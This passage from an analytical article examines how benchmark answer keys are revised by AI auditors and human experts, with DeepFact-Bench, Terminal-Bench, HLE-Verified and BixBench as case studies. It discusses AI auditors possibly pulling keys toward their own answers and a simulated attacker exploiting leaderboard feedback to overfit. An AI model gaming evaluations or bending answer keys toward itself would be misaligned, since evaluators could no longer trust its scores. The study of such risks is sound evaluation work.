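| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 50.2% | 30.1 | 46.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2% | 48.2% | 34.0 | 38.8% |
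| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 14.2% | 48.5% | 34.3 | 38.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8.3% | 43.1% | 34.8 | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 52.5% | 38.0 | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.9% | 47.5% | 39.6 | 36.4% |

Alibaba's own model has the median gain, so there is no sign that the company's revision favoured it. The seven models also stayed in the same order on the whole exam, except that Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 were tied before the revision and Claude was ahead after it.

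The gains differ by almost ten points, but that alone does not suggest favouritism, because the two models that gained least had the highest scores before the revision and so had less room to improve. Investigating further would require knowing whether DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2, which gained most, had helped with the repairs. Zhai and colleagues describe the models they used only as "multiple frontier multimodal solvers".

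The last and second columns also show that, after the revision, every model did better on the repaired questions than on the whole exam, by 14 points in Grok's case. This could be because models had pulled the new answers toward their own, but the published scores fit two other explanations equally well. The repaired questions may have looked hard only because their answers were wrong, or scores on the whole exam may be lower because it still includes the uncertain questions, some of which may have wrong answers.

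A revision in biology had a more lopsided result. BixBench tests whether agents can analyse real biological data. Phylo, a company that sells an agent called Biomni Lab, produced a revised set of 50 BixBench questions called BixBench-Verified-50. According to K-Dense, a competing company, Phylo worked with domain experts to remove problematic questions, clarify wording and correct answers. The table combines the scores in Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* with later Phylo scores, as reported by K-Dense.

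| Agent | Full BixBench | Revised 50 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Biomni Lab | 52.2% | 88.7% |
| Edison Analysis | 42.4% | 78.0% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 39.5% | 65.3% |

Phylo's agent, Biomni Lab, widened its lead over Claude Code from 12.7 points to 23.4, but its lead over Edison Analysis, a rival agent, hardly changed. The two columns cover different questions, so the wider lead may come entirely from which 50 questions were chosen, not from the corrections. Other agents have also scored well on the revised set. K-Dense reports 90.0% for its own agent, just above Biomni Lab, and *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50* reports very high scores for others. Any advantage the revised questions give Biomni Lab is therefore too small to keep other agents from catching up.

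### Terminal-Bench 2.1, where contestants also served as auditors

Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks, such as compiling a program or setting up a web server, that they carry out by typing commands. Each task has instructions, a software environment, a reference solution, and automatic tests that check whether the agent succeeded. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 were repaired to produce version 2.1.

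In 16 of these tasks, the instructions didn't match the tests. In 12, outside software or web content had changed since the release. (Buchanan and colleagues call this "task drift", which is unrelated to an answer key moving toward a system's tendencies.) Eight tasks had problems with the environment, such as too little memory. Some tasks had more than one defect.

The proposals came from three sources. Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, had already published fixes for 11 of the tasks, and users had reported problems with five. The team's own workflow found problems with 14, including two that the other sources had also identified. In that workflow, one AI agent gathers evidence, including records of leaderboard models' earlier attempts. A second identifies the defect and drafts a repair, and a third reruns the reference solution and challenges the diagnosis. Human maintainers decide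 what to accept.

Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on both versions. The rankings were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. Individual agents moved by up to three places. The line that best fits the results is

$$\text{new score} = 2.1 + 1.04 \times \text{old score}$$

An agent that scored 60% on the old version would therefore be expected to score about 64.5% on the new one. Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored more than seven points above the line and rose three places, while OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 scored below it.

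Both had also served as auditors. In a test of the workflow, each examined all 89 tasks, and they agreed closely on which defects were present ($\kappa = 0.80$, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). One auditor rose relative to the line and the other fell, so auditing did not give a general advantage, but it could still have helped one of them. For instance, if Claude had drafted most of the repairs and they favoured it, the scores would show this pattern. Buchanan and colleagues don't name the model that drafted the repairs in the released version, so the scores cannot show whether this happened.

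They do offer another explanation for the uneven gains, which is that 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, and fixing a hard task does little for an agent that rarely solves one. This fits the two weakest agents, which scored under 40% on the old version and lost accuracy on the new one. It doesn't explain why two strong agents ended up on opposite sides of the line.

Ordinary causes might explain the seven points, which amount to only about six tasks. Five of the repairs accounted for 63% of the total change in pass rates, because the old tests had been rejecting agents' valid solutions. An agent that could solve all five of those tasks would gain more than five points. The maintainers also extended the time limit on four tasks, which could have helped Claude Code in particular. On the new version, 68% of its failed attempts ended when time ran out, compared with 18% for Google's Gemini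 CLI.

The strongest evidence of honest correction is that some repairs lowered scores. Averaged over all agents, pass rates rose on 17 of the repaired tasks, fell on ten and stayed the same on one. One task had a broken environment that left its test with nothing to compare answers against, so the test accepted work it should have rejected. After the repair, the pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. Under audit-then-score, an agent that benefited from this fault would have had no reason to dispute it. The Terminal-Bench team could find it by rerunning the reference solution, which exposes a broken task whether or not any agent disputes it.

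Human maintainers also rejected much of what the AI auditors suggested. Compared with the final release, the workflow had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%, which works out to maintainers repairing 20 of the 35 tasks it flagged and eight that it didn't. These figures show that the maintainers weren't simply approving the auditors' work, but they don't measure the auditors' accuracy, because the auditors' findings had influenced the release.

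### A revision that openly suits one kind of system

Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified, an earlier revision by Z.ai that Buchanan and colleagues compared with their own, is a clearer example of a benchmark fitted to particular systems. Z.ai adjusted the environments of all 89 tasks to run properly under Claude Code. Z.ai reported that this alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Much of that gain was legitimate, because the agent had been crashing when a standard software package was missing.

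On five tasks, however, Z.ai also added a note saying that the agent cannot process images and must not open image or PDF files directly. For a model that can read images, the note is false and rules out a useful approach. Z.ai probably had a practical reason for the change, but it favours text-only models. Anyone can see this by reading the instructions, whereas a gradual change in how auditors judge evidence would not be visible there.

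The Terminal-Bench 2.1 team made no changes for a particular agent. When instructions and tests disagreed, Z.ai usually rewrote the instructions to state what the test checked, which can give away part of the solution. The 2.1 team more often changed the test to accept any correct solution. Both approaches remove the mismatch, but the resulting tasks differ in difficulty.

GLM 5.1, a Z.ai model, was among the models that gained most from version 2.1. When Buchanan and colleagues gave agents much more time, GLM 5.1 running in Claude Code solved eight more tasks on the new version than on the old one. It overtook GPT-5.4, whose result barely changed. Z.ai had flagged 11 of the 28 faulty tasks, so the repairs may have been concentrated on faults that its own model had run into. That would favour GLM 5.1 even if every repair were correct. But the new version also includes many other repairs,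 and no one has measured how much each group contributed.

### Checks that do not depend on the tested systems

The scores in these cases rarely show whether a revision corrected errors or tuned the benchmark to the verifiers it tests. An independent check of the answers can show this more reliably if it includes the doubtful ones.

*A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification of IEC 61131-3* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) presents a benchmark for tools that verify industrial control programs. These programs run pumps, valves and other machinery, and are often written in a graphical language called ladder logic. A verification tool tries to prove that a program always obeys a given safety rule, or to find a case where it breaks the rule. The benchmark has 83 program versions, each with an expected verdict. The team set 36 verdicts by designing the program so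 that the answer was known, and 29 by inserting a fault. For the other 18, they relied on agreement between tools, followed by a manual audit.

One of those tools, ESBMC-PLC, was the team's own, and the team then used it as the baseline for the finished suite. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that the tool was therefore not fully independent of the expected verdicts. ESBMC-PLC could read 45 of the program versions, matched the expected verdict on 43, and returned "unknown" on the other two.

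To test whether the verdicts merely reflected their own tool, they ran nuXmv, which uses an unrelated method. It agreed on all 24 versions of 12 simple interlocks (logic that stops two outputs from switching on together) and proved the two programs on which ESBMC-PLC had been inconclusive. This is good evidence for those verdicts, but people can work out the answers for these interlocks by inspection. The comparison did not cover ten tank controllers. For the safe versions of programs like these, the method relies on agreement between tools, so the independent check is missing where it would be most useful.

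Dantas and colleagues also did not change the expected verdicts to match their tool, ESBMC-PLC, when they had the chance. They had taken the verdicts for some timer and counter programs from an independent definition of the language. When they converted these programs to a format ESBMC-PLC could read, its results differed from several recorded verdicts because it models timers differently. They kept the verdicts but marked the tasks as unconfirmed. In all, 19 of the suite's 50 tasks have that status.

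Agreement between tools would not have caught the most serious mistake the team nearly made. Two public collections contained sabotaged versions of control programs, and the obvious safety rule to test concerned the valves. The saboteurs had left the valve logic alone and inserted an endless loop. Every tool could have correctly proved the valve rule, so the suite would have listed sabotaged programs as safe. The team found the problem by reading the altered code.

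As an independent check on the revision of MedCalc-Bench, physicians worked out 50 answers on their own, and these were closer to the new key than to the old one. This is better evidence of correction than the rise in the models' scores, because a key changed only to match the models' habits would not also have moved closer to the physicians' answers. But 50 questions are too few to show whether the remaining mistakes favour some models over others.

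People can also check the items that AI auditors pass as sound. Buchanan and colleagues applied their workflow to 34 tasks from Harbor-Index, which draws on 29 benchmarks. The workflow flagged 14 tasks. Harbor-Index's maintainers then reviewed all 34 by hand and confirmed defects in 12 of the 14. They also found three kinds of problem that the workflow had missed: a wrong reference answer, a grader that gave inconsistent results, and a question with two plausible answers. They would not have found these if they had reviewed only the flagged tasks.

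Human experts can also miss flaws in a benchmark. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five AI models audit BixBench-Verified-50. Several members of the team work at Phylo, which published the set. Phylo's experts had revised 17 of the 50 questions, and the researchers divided those revisions into 24 issues. The best single model identified 13 exactly, and the five together identified 20. All five also noticed that one reference solution silently discarded two biological samples the question never mentioned. The experts had not recorded this as a problem. Tu and colleagues suggest that people who know why a step makes sense can fail to see that the instructions omit it.

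That finding is persuasive because anyone can confirm it by comparing the question with the code. Five models agreeing that a rationale sounds convincing would be much weaker evidence. In an opposite case, an expert had added a requirement to report a result as a decimal, although the grader already accepted percentages. The models were less strict, and Tu and colleagues think the models had the better argument. Tu and colleagues also note that corrections to another benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, raised scores in some settings and lowered them in others, as the repairs to Terminal-Bench did.

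None of these projects measured drift directly. Measuring it would require people who had seen neither the old nor the new answers to recheck a random sample of the whole key, including undisputed answers. They could then test whether the key's remaining mistakes matched the challengers' verdicts more often than they matched the verdicts of other, equally accurate systems. DeepFact's hidden claims come closest, but most of them are planted errors.

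### When the model in the loop is at a disadvantage

In some benchmarks, a model influences which questions appear, usually in a way that biases the benchmark against that model. Huang and colleagues cite Adversarial NLI (2020), which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and Dynabench (2021), a platform for creating such tests. People write questions and try them on a current model, looking for ones it gets wrong. As models improve, new rounds add harder questions.

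Suppose three models each answer 800 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, and the organisers keep only the 200 that model A gets wrong. Model A scores zero. Model B makes similar mistakes to A and gets 120 of the 200 wrong, so it scores 40%. Model C makes unrelated mistakes and scores about 80%. All three are equally accurate on the original 1,000 questions, but the benchmark penalises B for resembling A, the model in the loop. Under audit-then-score, a wrong revision instead rewards models for this kind of resemblance.

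This kind of selection also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong on 50 of the 1,000 candidates, a model that answers 80% of the other 950 correctly will fail 190 of them. It will also appear to fail nearly all of the 50, because a right answer doesn't match the key. The organisers would then keep about 240 questions, about 50 of them with a wrong key, which raises the error rate from 5% to 21%.

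Humanity's Last Exam screened out questions that leading models of the time could answer, so the same effect probably helped let faulty items into the exam. It may also explain much of the large rise in scores on the repaired questions in HLE-Verified. Some of those questions had passed the screen only because the models' correct answers didn't match the key. Correcting them gives models back the points they lost in the screening, so scores can rise without any drift.

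SmolAgents was used to challenge DeepFact-Bench's answer key in the first round, but it had already influenced the choice of sentences, because those it flagged as doubtful were more likely to enter the benchmark. This selection made the test harder for SmolAgents if it errs more often on sentences it flags than on those it accepts, and easier if it errs less often on them. Its score of 68.8% therefore may not match its accuracy on sentences drawn at random from the same reports.

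## Hidden test claims, expert re-audits and limits on cumulative change

Huang and colleagues plan two safeguards against drift in DeepFact-Bench. The maintainers will use the hidden test claims to check whether the answer key is getting worse, and human experts will re-audit it after a set amount of change. The re-audits matter more because the 143 hidden claims are too few and too unlike ordinary claims to reveal a small drift.

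### The published policy

AI agents will do most of the future auditing. To save money, the maintainers will start an audit only when a challenger gets more of the hidden claims right than the current key. They will release accepted revisions in batches. Experts will recalibrate the benchmark periodically until the key is right on every hidden claim. They will also re-audit it once cumulative updates exceed 5% of its verdicts. The maintainers may stop revising when the audit budget runs out, when accuracy on the hidden claims levels off above a target, or when a planned maintenance period ends.

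The paper states the 5% rule in two ways. The main text counts all cumulative updates, while an appendix counts only "agent-driven" ones and gives 5% as an approximate example. Suppose human auditors change 40 of the benchmark's 944 verdicts and agents change another 20. The total change of 6.4% calls for a re-audit under the main text's rule but not under the appendix's, because agents changed only 2.1% of the verdicts.

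The paper also doesn't say whether the 5% is a share of the whole benchmark or of the test split. Exceeding it takes 48 changes in the first case but only 32 in the second. It is also unclear how to count a verdict that changes and later changes back. Two people could therefore read the same changelog and disagree about whether a re-audit is due. The maintainers could settle both questions in a few sentences.

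The team has already applied the entry rule in a different form. It barred GPT-Researcher and the older fact-checkers from challenging the key based on a comparison with DeepFact-Eval, not with the key. The two standards can differ considerably. After the first round, for instance, the key was right on 115 hidden claims and its challenger, SmolAgents, on 104.

The goal of 100% on the hidden claims also has problems. The students accepted all but one of the intended answers, so a perfect score would require the key to contain an answer that an expert rejects. A perfect score would also end the audits, since no challenger can beat a perfect key. Even then, 100% on 143 claims would be consistent with an error rate of about 2% on similar claims.

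The maintainers know the intended answers to the hidden claims, so they could reach 100% on them immediately by copying those answers into the key. The hidden claims would then be useless for checking the rest of the benchmark, so their verdicts have to come from the same audits as all the others.

### How large a decline the hidden claims can detect

After the third round, the key was right on 130 of the 143 hidden claims, or 90.9%. The 95% margin of error is

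$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.909 \times 0.091}{143}} \approx 0.047$$

so the key's accuracy on claims of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 96%. That calculation treats the claims as independent, but they come from only 15 reports, with an average of 9.5 per report. If errors within a report have a correlation of 0.1, the margin grows from 4.7 points to 6.4.

The margin is smaller when maintainers compare two versions of the key, because both are scored on the same hidden claims and only the verdicts that changed between them matter. If revisions were equally likely to help or hurt, all of five changed verdicts would go from right to wrong about 3% of the time, and all of four about 6% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, maintainers need at least five such changes to show that revisions are doing more harm than good.

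The table shows how often the hidden claims would provide that much evidence. It assumes that wrong revisions affect hidden and ordinary claims equally and that no hidden verdict is corrected in the meantime.

| Share of the key that revisions have made wrong | Wrong verdicts in the test split | Chance of at least five losses among the hidden claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 2% |
| 2% | 12 | 16% |
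| 3% | 19 | 43% |
| 5% | 31 | 85% |

The 5% rule would therefore usually take effect before the hidden claims clearly showed a problem. If a third of the revisions are wrong, about 1.7% of the key will have become wrong by the time 5% of it has changed. The chance of five losses would then be only about 9%.

Maintainers don't have to wait for five losses, however. They know the answers to the hidden claims, so even one change from right to wrong is a definite mistake, and they can read the rationale that persuaded the auditor. Overall accuracy can rise despite such mistakes. If four hidden verdicts improve and two get worse, it rises by 1.4 points. Reporting gains and losses separately would take almost no effort and would make the hidden claims much more useful.

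### Drift that the hidden claims would miss

Only 23 of the 143 hidden claims are true, which makes the set particularly poor at detecting auditors who become too strict. Such an auditor still correctly rejects the planted errors, so the problem shows up only on the true claims.

Among the test sentences without a planted error, 27% are unsupported, leaving about 366 supported. If stricter auditors wrongly changed 3% of these, the test split would gain 11 wrong verdicts, enough to lower a good verifier's score by up to 1.8 points. But even if the 23 true hidden claims were just as likely to be wrongly changed, there would be a 50% chance that none of them was. They are probably less likely to be, because the researchers chose narrow sentences with explicit citations, for which evidence is easy to find.

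The maintainers could correct for the unusual mix by measuring accuracy separately on true and false claims, then weighting the results to match the mix in ordinary sentences. But the result would depend heavily on the 23 true claims. If the key is right on about 91% of each kind, the margin of error would be almost 9 points, nearly twice as wide as before, so adding true claims would help more than reweighting.

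Auditors who become too lenient are easier to detect, because they might pass some of the 120 claims with planted errors. However, an auditor could become more lenient about borderline cases and still catch a swapped citation or a tripled number.

More hidden claims of the same kind would not solve this problem. The researchers wanted claims whose answers they could be sure of, and auditors' preferences about evidence matter least on such claims. They could add borderline sentences, such as the one that calls Natural Questions a "multi-hop" question set, but the "known" answer would then be one expert's interpretation. Hidden claims are therefore much more useful for checking whether auditors still catch factual errors than for checking whether the meaning of Supported has changed.

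The students have also learned which claims were hidden, so the maintainers can't test them with those claims again. A re-audit will need either new specialists in the same narrow fields or new hidden claims. Hidden claims with planted errors would be easy to make.

### Why lucky challengers pass the entry test

The hidden claims also decide which challengers get an audit. With the key right on 130, a challenger has to get at least 131. Suppose five challengers apply, and each has a true accuracy of 90.9%, the same as the key's score. Each has a 46% chance of passing, and if their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

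$$1 - (1 - 0.458)^5 \approx 0.95$$

In practice, verifiers tend to make similar mistakes, so the chance is between 46% and 95%, which is still high for a test that none of them should pass.

The maintainers could require a larger margin. The next table compares the current rule with one that requires at least 136 correct answers, six more than the key has.

| True accuracy of each challenger | One challenger gets 131 or more | At least one of five does | One challenger gets 136 or more | At least one of five does |
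|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 6% | 26% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 90.9% | 46% | 95% | 5% | 21% |
| 95% | 97% | nearly 100% | 58% | 99% |

The stricter rule rejects most challengers that are no better than the key, but it also rejects a clearly better one 42% of the time. No threshold avoids both problems when there are only 143 claims.

Choosing the challenger with the best score also inflates the result. If five challengers are equally accurate and their results are independent, the highest score will on average be 2.8 points above their true accuracy. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect, known as the winner's curse, on public leaderboards. Its method repeatedly resamples a benchmark's tasks, re-ranks the models each time, and measures how much being ranked first inflates a score. Across 14 benchmarks, the paper estimates that the top score was too high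 by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points.

One of those benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on 500 software tasks. Two models were tied for first place at 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues estimate that this was 0.9 points too high. The benchmark's record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than that. Keeping the tasks secret would not help, because the inflation comes from chance in which tasks the benchmark contains. The remedy is a larger test. Their approximation gives the required number of tasks as

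$$N \gtrsim \left(\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the inflation one is willing to accept and $\delta$ depends on how many close competitors there are and how much their results vary. For the five hypothetical challengers, $\delta$ is about 0.33, so keeping the inflation below one point would take about 1,100 hidden claims. That is more than the whole benchmark contains.

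All this happens even if nobody tries to do well on the hidden claims. Repeated testing adds another risk, because developers can keep the changes that raise their score. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that this can produce a system fitted to a particular test set, and proposes ways to reveal less about that set. In the paper's Thresholdout method, a developer first measures a result on training data, and the algorithm compares it with the result on the secret test data. If the two are close, the developer learns only that they are close. Otherwise, the algorithm returns the test result with random noise added.

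*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a leaderboard designed for the same problem. It updates the best score only when a submission beats it by a large enough margin, so developers can't build on small, lucky gains. DeepFact's maintainers could likewise require a clear margin and tell a challenger only whether it passed.

Such precautions matter more when people use the test often. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites an extreme case, the ARC Prize, a competition in abstract reasoning. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks and acknowledged a risk of overfitting. By comparison, DeepFact-Bench has had three challengers.

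Ordinary reuse of benchmarks has often done little harm. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a review of more than 100 machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. One explanation is that developers mostly respond to clear improvements, much as Blum and Hardt's leaderboard makes them do. But this protection weakens when a benchmark reports several scores, because a submission can then set a new record in many ways.

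To show this, Allouah and Duchi simulated attacks on four multi-task benchmarks. The attacker submitted thousands of random combinations of two models and used the feedback to build a final entry. When the attacker learned only of new records in the overall score, the final entry took first place on the reused tasks but not on fresh ones in an average of 49% of trials. When the attacker also saw the per-task results of any submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task, the average was 95%. DeepFact's maintainers are unlikely to receive thousands of submissions, but they would be wise not to publish hidden-claim results by field or type of error.

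A challenger who passes by luck does limited damage, because they still have to win each dispute. The more serious problem is that lucky passes lead to more wrong challenges to the key, some of which will succeed. The entry test also becomes harder to pass as the key improves. If the key were right on 140 hidden claims, a challenger with a true accuracy of 95% would have about a 2% chance of beating it. That would slow drift but leave errors in the ordinary claims uncorrected.

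### What a 5% change can do to scores

The 5% rule does not depend on the hidden claims, and its effect on scores is easy to bound. If a revision changes a share $c$ of the verdicts, each change can add or remove one point for a verifier, so no verifier's score can move by more than $c$. The gap between two verifiers, P and Q, can move by twice as much:

$$|\Delta S_P| \le c, \qquad |\Delta(S_P - S_Q)| \le 2c$$

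$S_P$ and $S_Q$ are the scores of P and Q. If 5% of the verdicts change, each score can move by at most 5 points and the gap between them by at most 10. The gap moves by the full 10 points only if P and Q disagree on every changed claim and the new verdicts either all agree with P or all agree with Q.

A single 5% revision therefore could not erase DeepFact-Eval's 14.3-point lead over GPT-Researcher. DeepFact-Eval's GPT-5 version leads its GPT-4.1 version by only 3.8 points, so a revision could in principle reverse their order. The bounds apply to the whole benchmark, not to each field. The test split has about 124 claims per field on average, so if all 32 changes fell in one field, they would affect about a quarter of that field's verdicts.

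Real revisions usually move scores much less than the bounds allow. The changes to Terminal-Bench affected 28 of its 89 tasks, or 31%, so one score could have moved by 31 points and the gap between two scores by 63. Buchanan and colleagues report that the largest change in any agent's score was about 12 points. At the same rate, a 5% revision would move a score by about 2 points. This is only a rough guide, because an agent's results may also vary between runs of the same task, and repairs to software tasks differ from changes to factual verdicts.

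Many of the changes will also be correct. In DeepFact's first round, about one in nine accepted revisions on hidden claims was wrong. At that rate, revising 5% of the verdicts would wrongly change about 0.6% of them, which could give one verifier a false lead of at most 1.1 points. If a third of the revisions were wrong, as may happen once the key has fewer errors to correct, the false lead could be at most 3.3 points. A 5% threshold is therefore reasonable for a single cycle of revision if experts then find most of the mistakes.

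### Why errors can still build up

The 5% rule sets when the maintainers call in experts, but it doesn't limit how much the key can change before the experts arrive or over the life of the benchmark. The maintainers release revisions in batches, so one large batch could change 10% of the verdicts before any expert looks at them. Huang and colleagues describe the expert checks as periodic, so the count presumably starts again after each one. Any mistake the experts miss then stays in the key, and the next 5% of changes is added to it.

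Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 claims and agents revise 50 verdicts in each cycle, 12 of them wrongly. Experts then find and reverse two thirds of the wrong revisions they check. The table compares checking only the latest 50 revisions with checking all revisions to date.

| Cycles completed | Revisions made by agents | Wrong revisions left, if experts check only the latest | Largest false lead these could cause | Wrong revisions left, if experts check all revisions |
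|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 4 | 0.8 points | 4 |
| 2 | 100 | 8 | 1.6 points | 5.3 |
| 3 | 150 | 12 | 2.4 points | 5.8 |
| 5 | 250 | 20 | 4.0 points | 6.0 |
| 10 | 500 | 40 | 8.0 points | 6.0 |

If experts check only recent changes, the number of wrong revisions grows by four every cycle, even though each re-audit meets its own standard. If they also keep rechecking old revisions, the number levels off at about six. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes an expert is as likely to catch an old mistake as a new one, when a rationale that has already convinced one expert will probably convince others.

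*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) analyses a similar problem in AI agents that modify their own instructions, memory or tools. A single change might make an agent only slightly worse at something it could do before, but many such changes can add up. Lonkar therefore compares each new version with a fixed reference version, not the previous version.

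Sooner or later the reference itself needs replacing, and losses could then build up from one reference to the next. Lonkar requires a separate comparison, called a bridge test, between the old reference and the new one. If the $k$-th replacement may be worse than its predecessor by at most $\rho_k$, and the current version may be worse than the latest reference by at most $\epsilon$, then after $K$ replacements the total loss is at most

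$$\epsilon + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\rho_k$$

If the maintainers allow one point per replacement and two points for the current version, the agent could be up to seven points worse than the original after five replacements. They can use the formula to see this total when they choose the allowances, but it doesn't prevent the loss.

For DeepFact-Bench, this would mean comparing each release with the last version that experts had checked thoroughly, and keeping a running total that doesn't reset after a re-audit. The formal guarantee would be much harder to copy because it requires fresh test data for every proposed change, and a lot of it, since Lonkar's statistical bounds are conservative. In one simulation with an unbiased evaluator, only 53% of the beneficial changes were accepted, even with 5,000 test observations and 5,000 calibration observations per measure. Experts could not check that many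 research claims at a reasonable cost.

The simulation also shows why agent auditors need to be checked against people. When the evaluator strongly overrated the proposed changes, a rule that relied on its judgments accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated runs. A rule that first measured the evaluator's bias accepted no harmful changes. The data were artificial and the bias was large, so these figures are weak evidence of how often real auditors would fail.

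### Whether a hard cap would work better

A stronger rule would cap total changes at a fixed share of the original verdicts. The bounds of $c$ and $2c$ would then hold for the whole life of the benchmark instead of one cycle. But a cap blocks correct revisions as well as wrong ones, and DeepFact-Bench needed many corrections at first.

In the first round, the students changed 36 of the 143 hidden verdicts, or 25%. A 5% cap would have allowed seven changes. With the same proportion of correct changes, the key's accuracy would have risen from 60.8% to about 65% instead of 80.4%. The cap would have prevented about three wrong revisions, but also about 26 correct ones.

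The trade-off is less severe now that the key is more accurate. Suppose a fourth challenger would lead to nine correct revisions and three wrong ones on the hidden claims. A cap of seven changes would cut the net gain from about six claims to three or four. But a permanent 5% cap would be too low. The key is still wrong on 9% of the hidden claims, so if the error rate elsewhere is similar, the cap would leave at least 4% of verdicts wrong even if every permitted change were correct.

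Other maintainers have adopted related rules, but published proposals to cap changes to an answer key are hard to find. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting malicious add-ons for AI agents, forbids any change to the labels in a published version. Revised labels go into a new release, and old results remain tied to the old release. This keeps each version stable but doesn't limit how much the labels can change from one version to the next.

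As a compromise, the maintainers could cap only the changes that experts haven't checked. Once agents had changed 5% of the verdicts, the maintainers would stop accepting revisions until a re-audit was complete. Changes that experts confirmed would no longer count towards the limit. At most 5% of the key would rest on agents' judgement alone at any time, and there would be no permanent limit on correcting errors. Mistakes that experts missed could still build up, so the maintainers would also need the running total.

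Past rounds suggest that agents would reach this limit often. The second round increased the number of correct hidden verdicts in the key by seven and the third by eight, so those rounds changed at least 4.9% and 5.6% of the hidden verdicts. Verdicts on ordinary claims may have changed less, and human experts audited those rounds, so none of these changes would count as agent-driven. But if agents revise the key at a similar rate, experts will have to re-audit it after roughly every round.

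### Audit frequency, strictness and cost

Maintainers can also slow change by auditing fewer disputes. Huang and colleagues replayed the study, auditing only a random share of the disputes, and the table gives the key's accuracy on the hidden claims in each round.

| Share of disputes audited | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 72.0% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
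| 75% | 73.4% | 81.8% | 89.5% |
| 100% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 90.9% |

Auditing half the disputes for three rounds gave the same accuracy as auditing all of them for two. Auditing three quarters of them achieved about 95% of the total improvement. Skipping some disputes therefore has little effect on accuracy in the long run, as long as later challengers raise them again.

However, it gives little protection against drift. A random selection leaves out correct and incorrect challenges in equal proportion, so the key changes more slowly but the same fraction of its revisions is wrong. The replay also reused the students' recorded decisions. If the key had actually changed more slowly, the students would have compared different rationales and might have ruled differently.

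Requiring both a human and an agent to approve each revision targets wrong changes more directly. Under that rule, the key was right on about three more hidden claims after the second round and one fewer after the third, so the experiment doesn't show whether the stricter rule is better. How well the rule limits drift would depend on the agent, because an agent that shares the challenger's mistakes would approve the revisions the human should have rejected.

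The cost of expert work fell sharply over the rounds, partly because there were fewer claims to check and partly because the experts spent less time on each one. Compared with the opening round, time per claim was about 45% lower in the first audit and 70% lower in the next two.

Huang and colleagues attribute the time saved to fewer conflicts and to the experts' growing familiarity with the reports and evidence. That familiarity may also make the experts less likely to question what they have already accepted. New experts would be more independent, but would probably need about as long per claim as the students did at the start.

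Re-auditing only the changed verdicts would be cheap. If the test split accounted for 400 of the project's expert-hours, checking 32 changed verdicts at the original pace would take about 14 hours, or roughly $400 at the students' average pay of $30 an hour. Rechecking all 621 test claims would take about 260 hours and cost nearly $8,000. For the smaller re-audit, finding new specialists in the right narrow fields may be harder than funding the work.

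No one has yet reported a re-audit under the 5% rule, so it is unknown how many wrong revisions one would catch. The example above assumes two thirds, which could be too high because the students, working alone, missed more than a quarter of the planted errors.

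## Auditing agreements, separating roles and fixing versions

Re-auditing recent revisions and capping the number of changes deal with verdicts that have changed. But many of the errors that the verifier and the answer key share are in verdicts that never changed because nobody disputed them. Maintainers can find these errors only by checking claims on which the verifier and the key agree.

### Checking a sample of the agreed answers

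The FDA's guidance on diagnostic tests describes a way to do this without checking every agreement. Researchers check every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements against a true reference standard, the best available way to establish who has the disease. They then weight the sample to represent all the agreements.

DeepFact's first round can serve as a trial of this design, because the hidden test claims have known answers. SmolAgents and the students' first verdicts agreed on 80 of the 143 hidden claims, and both were wrong on 16 of those. Suppose the maintainers had not known this and had asked experts to check a random 40 of the 80. On average, the experts would find eight shared errors, or 20%. The 95% margin of error is

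$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{40}\times\frac{80-40}{80-1}} \approx 0.09$$

The second fraction narrows the margin because the sample covers half the agreements. The maintainers would conclude that between 9 and 23 of the 80 agreements were shared errors.

They could then correct SmolAgents' score. If $A$ is the number of claims on which the verifier and the key agreed before the audit, $\hat{e}$ the estimated share of those on which both were wrong, and $k$ the number of accepted challenges, then

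$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{A(1-\hat{e}) + k}{N} = \frac{80 \times 0.8 + 36}{143} \approx 69.9\%$$

with a margin of about 5 points. SmolAgents' true accuracy on these claims was 72.7%, and its uncorrected score after the audit was 81.1%. The correction therefore reduces the average error from 8.4 points to 2.8. The remaining error comes from the disputes, where the students accepted four wrong challenges and rejected eight correct ones. Sampling the agreements can't reveal those mistakes.

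The experts who check the sample will also make mistakes. If they caught 70% of the shared errors and never overturned a correct verdict, they would report a rate of 14% instead of 20%, and the corrected score would be 3.4 points higher. Maintainers can adjust for this by mixing fresh hidden test claims into the sample. If the experts catch a share $s$ of the known errors and wrongly overturn a share $f$ of the known correct verdicts, then

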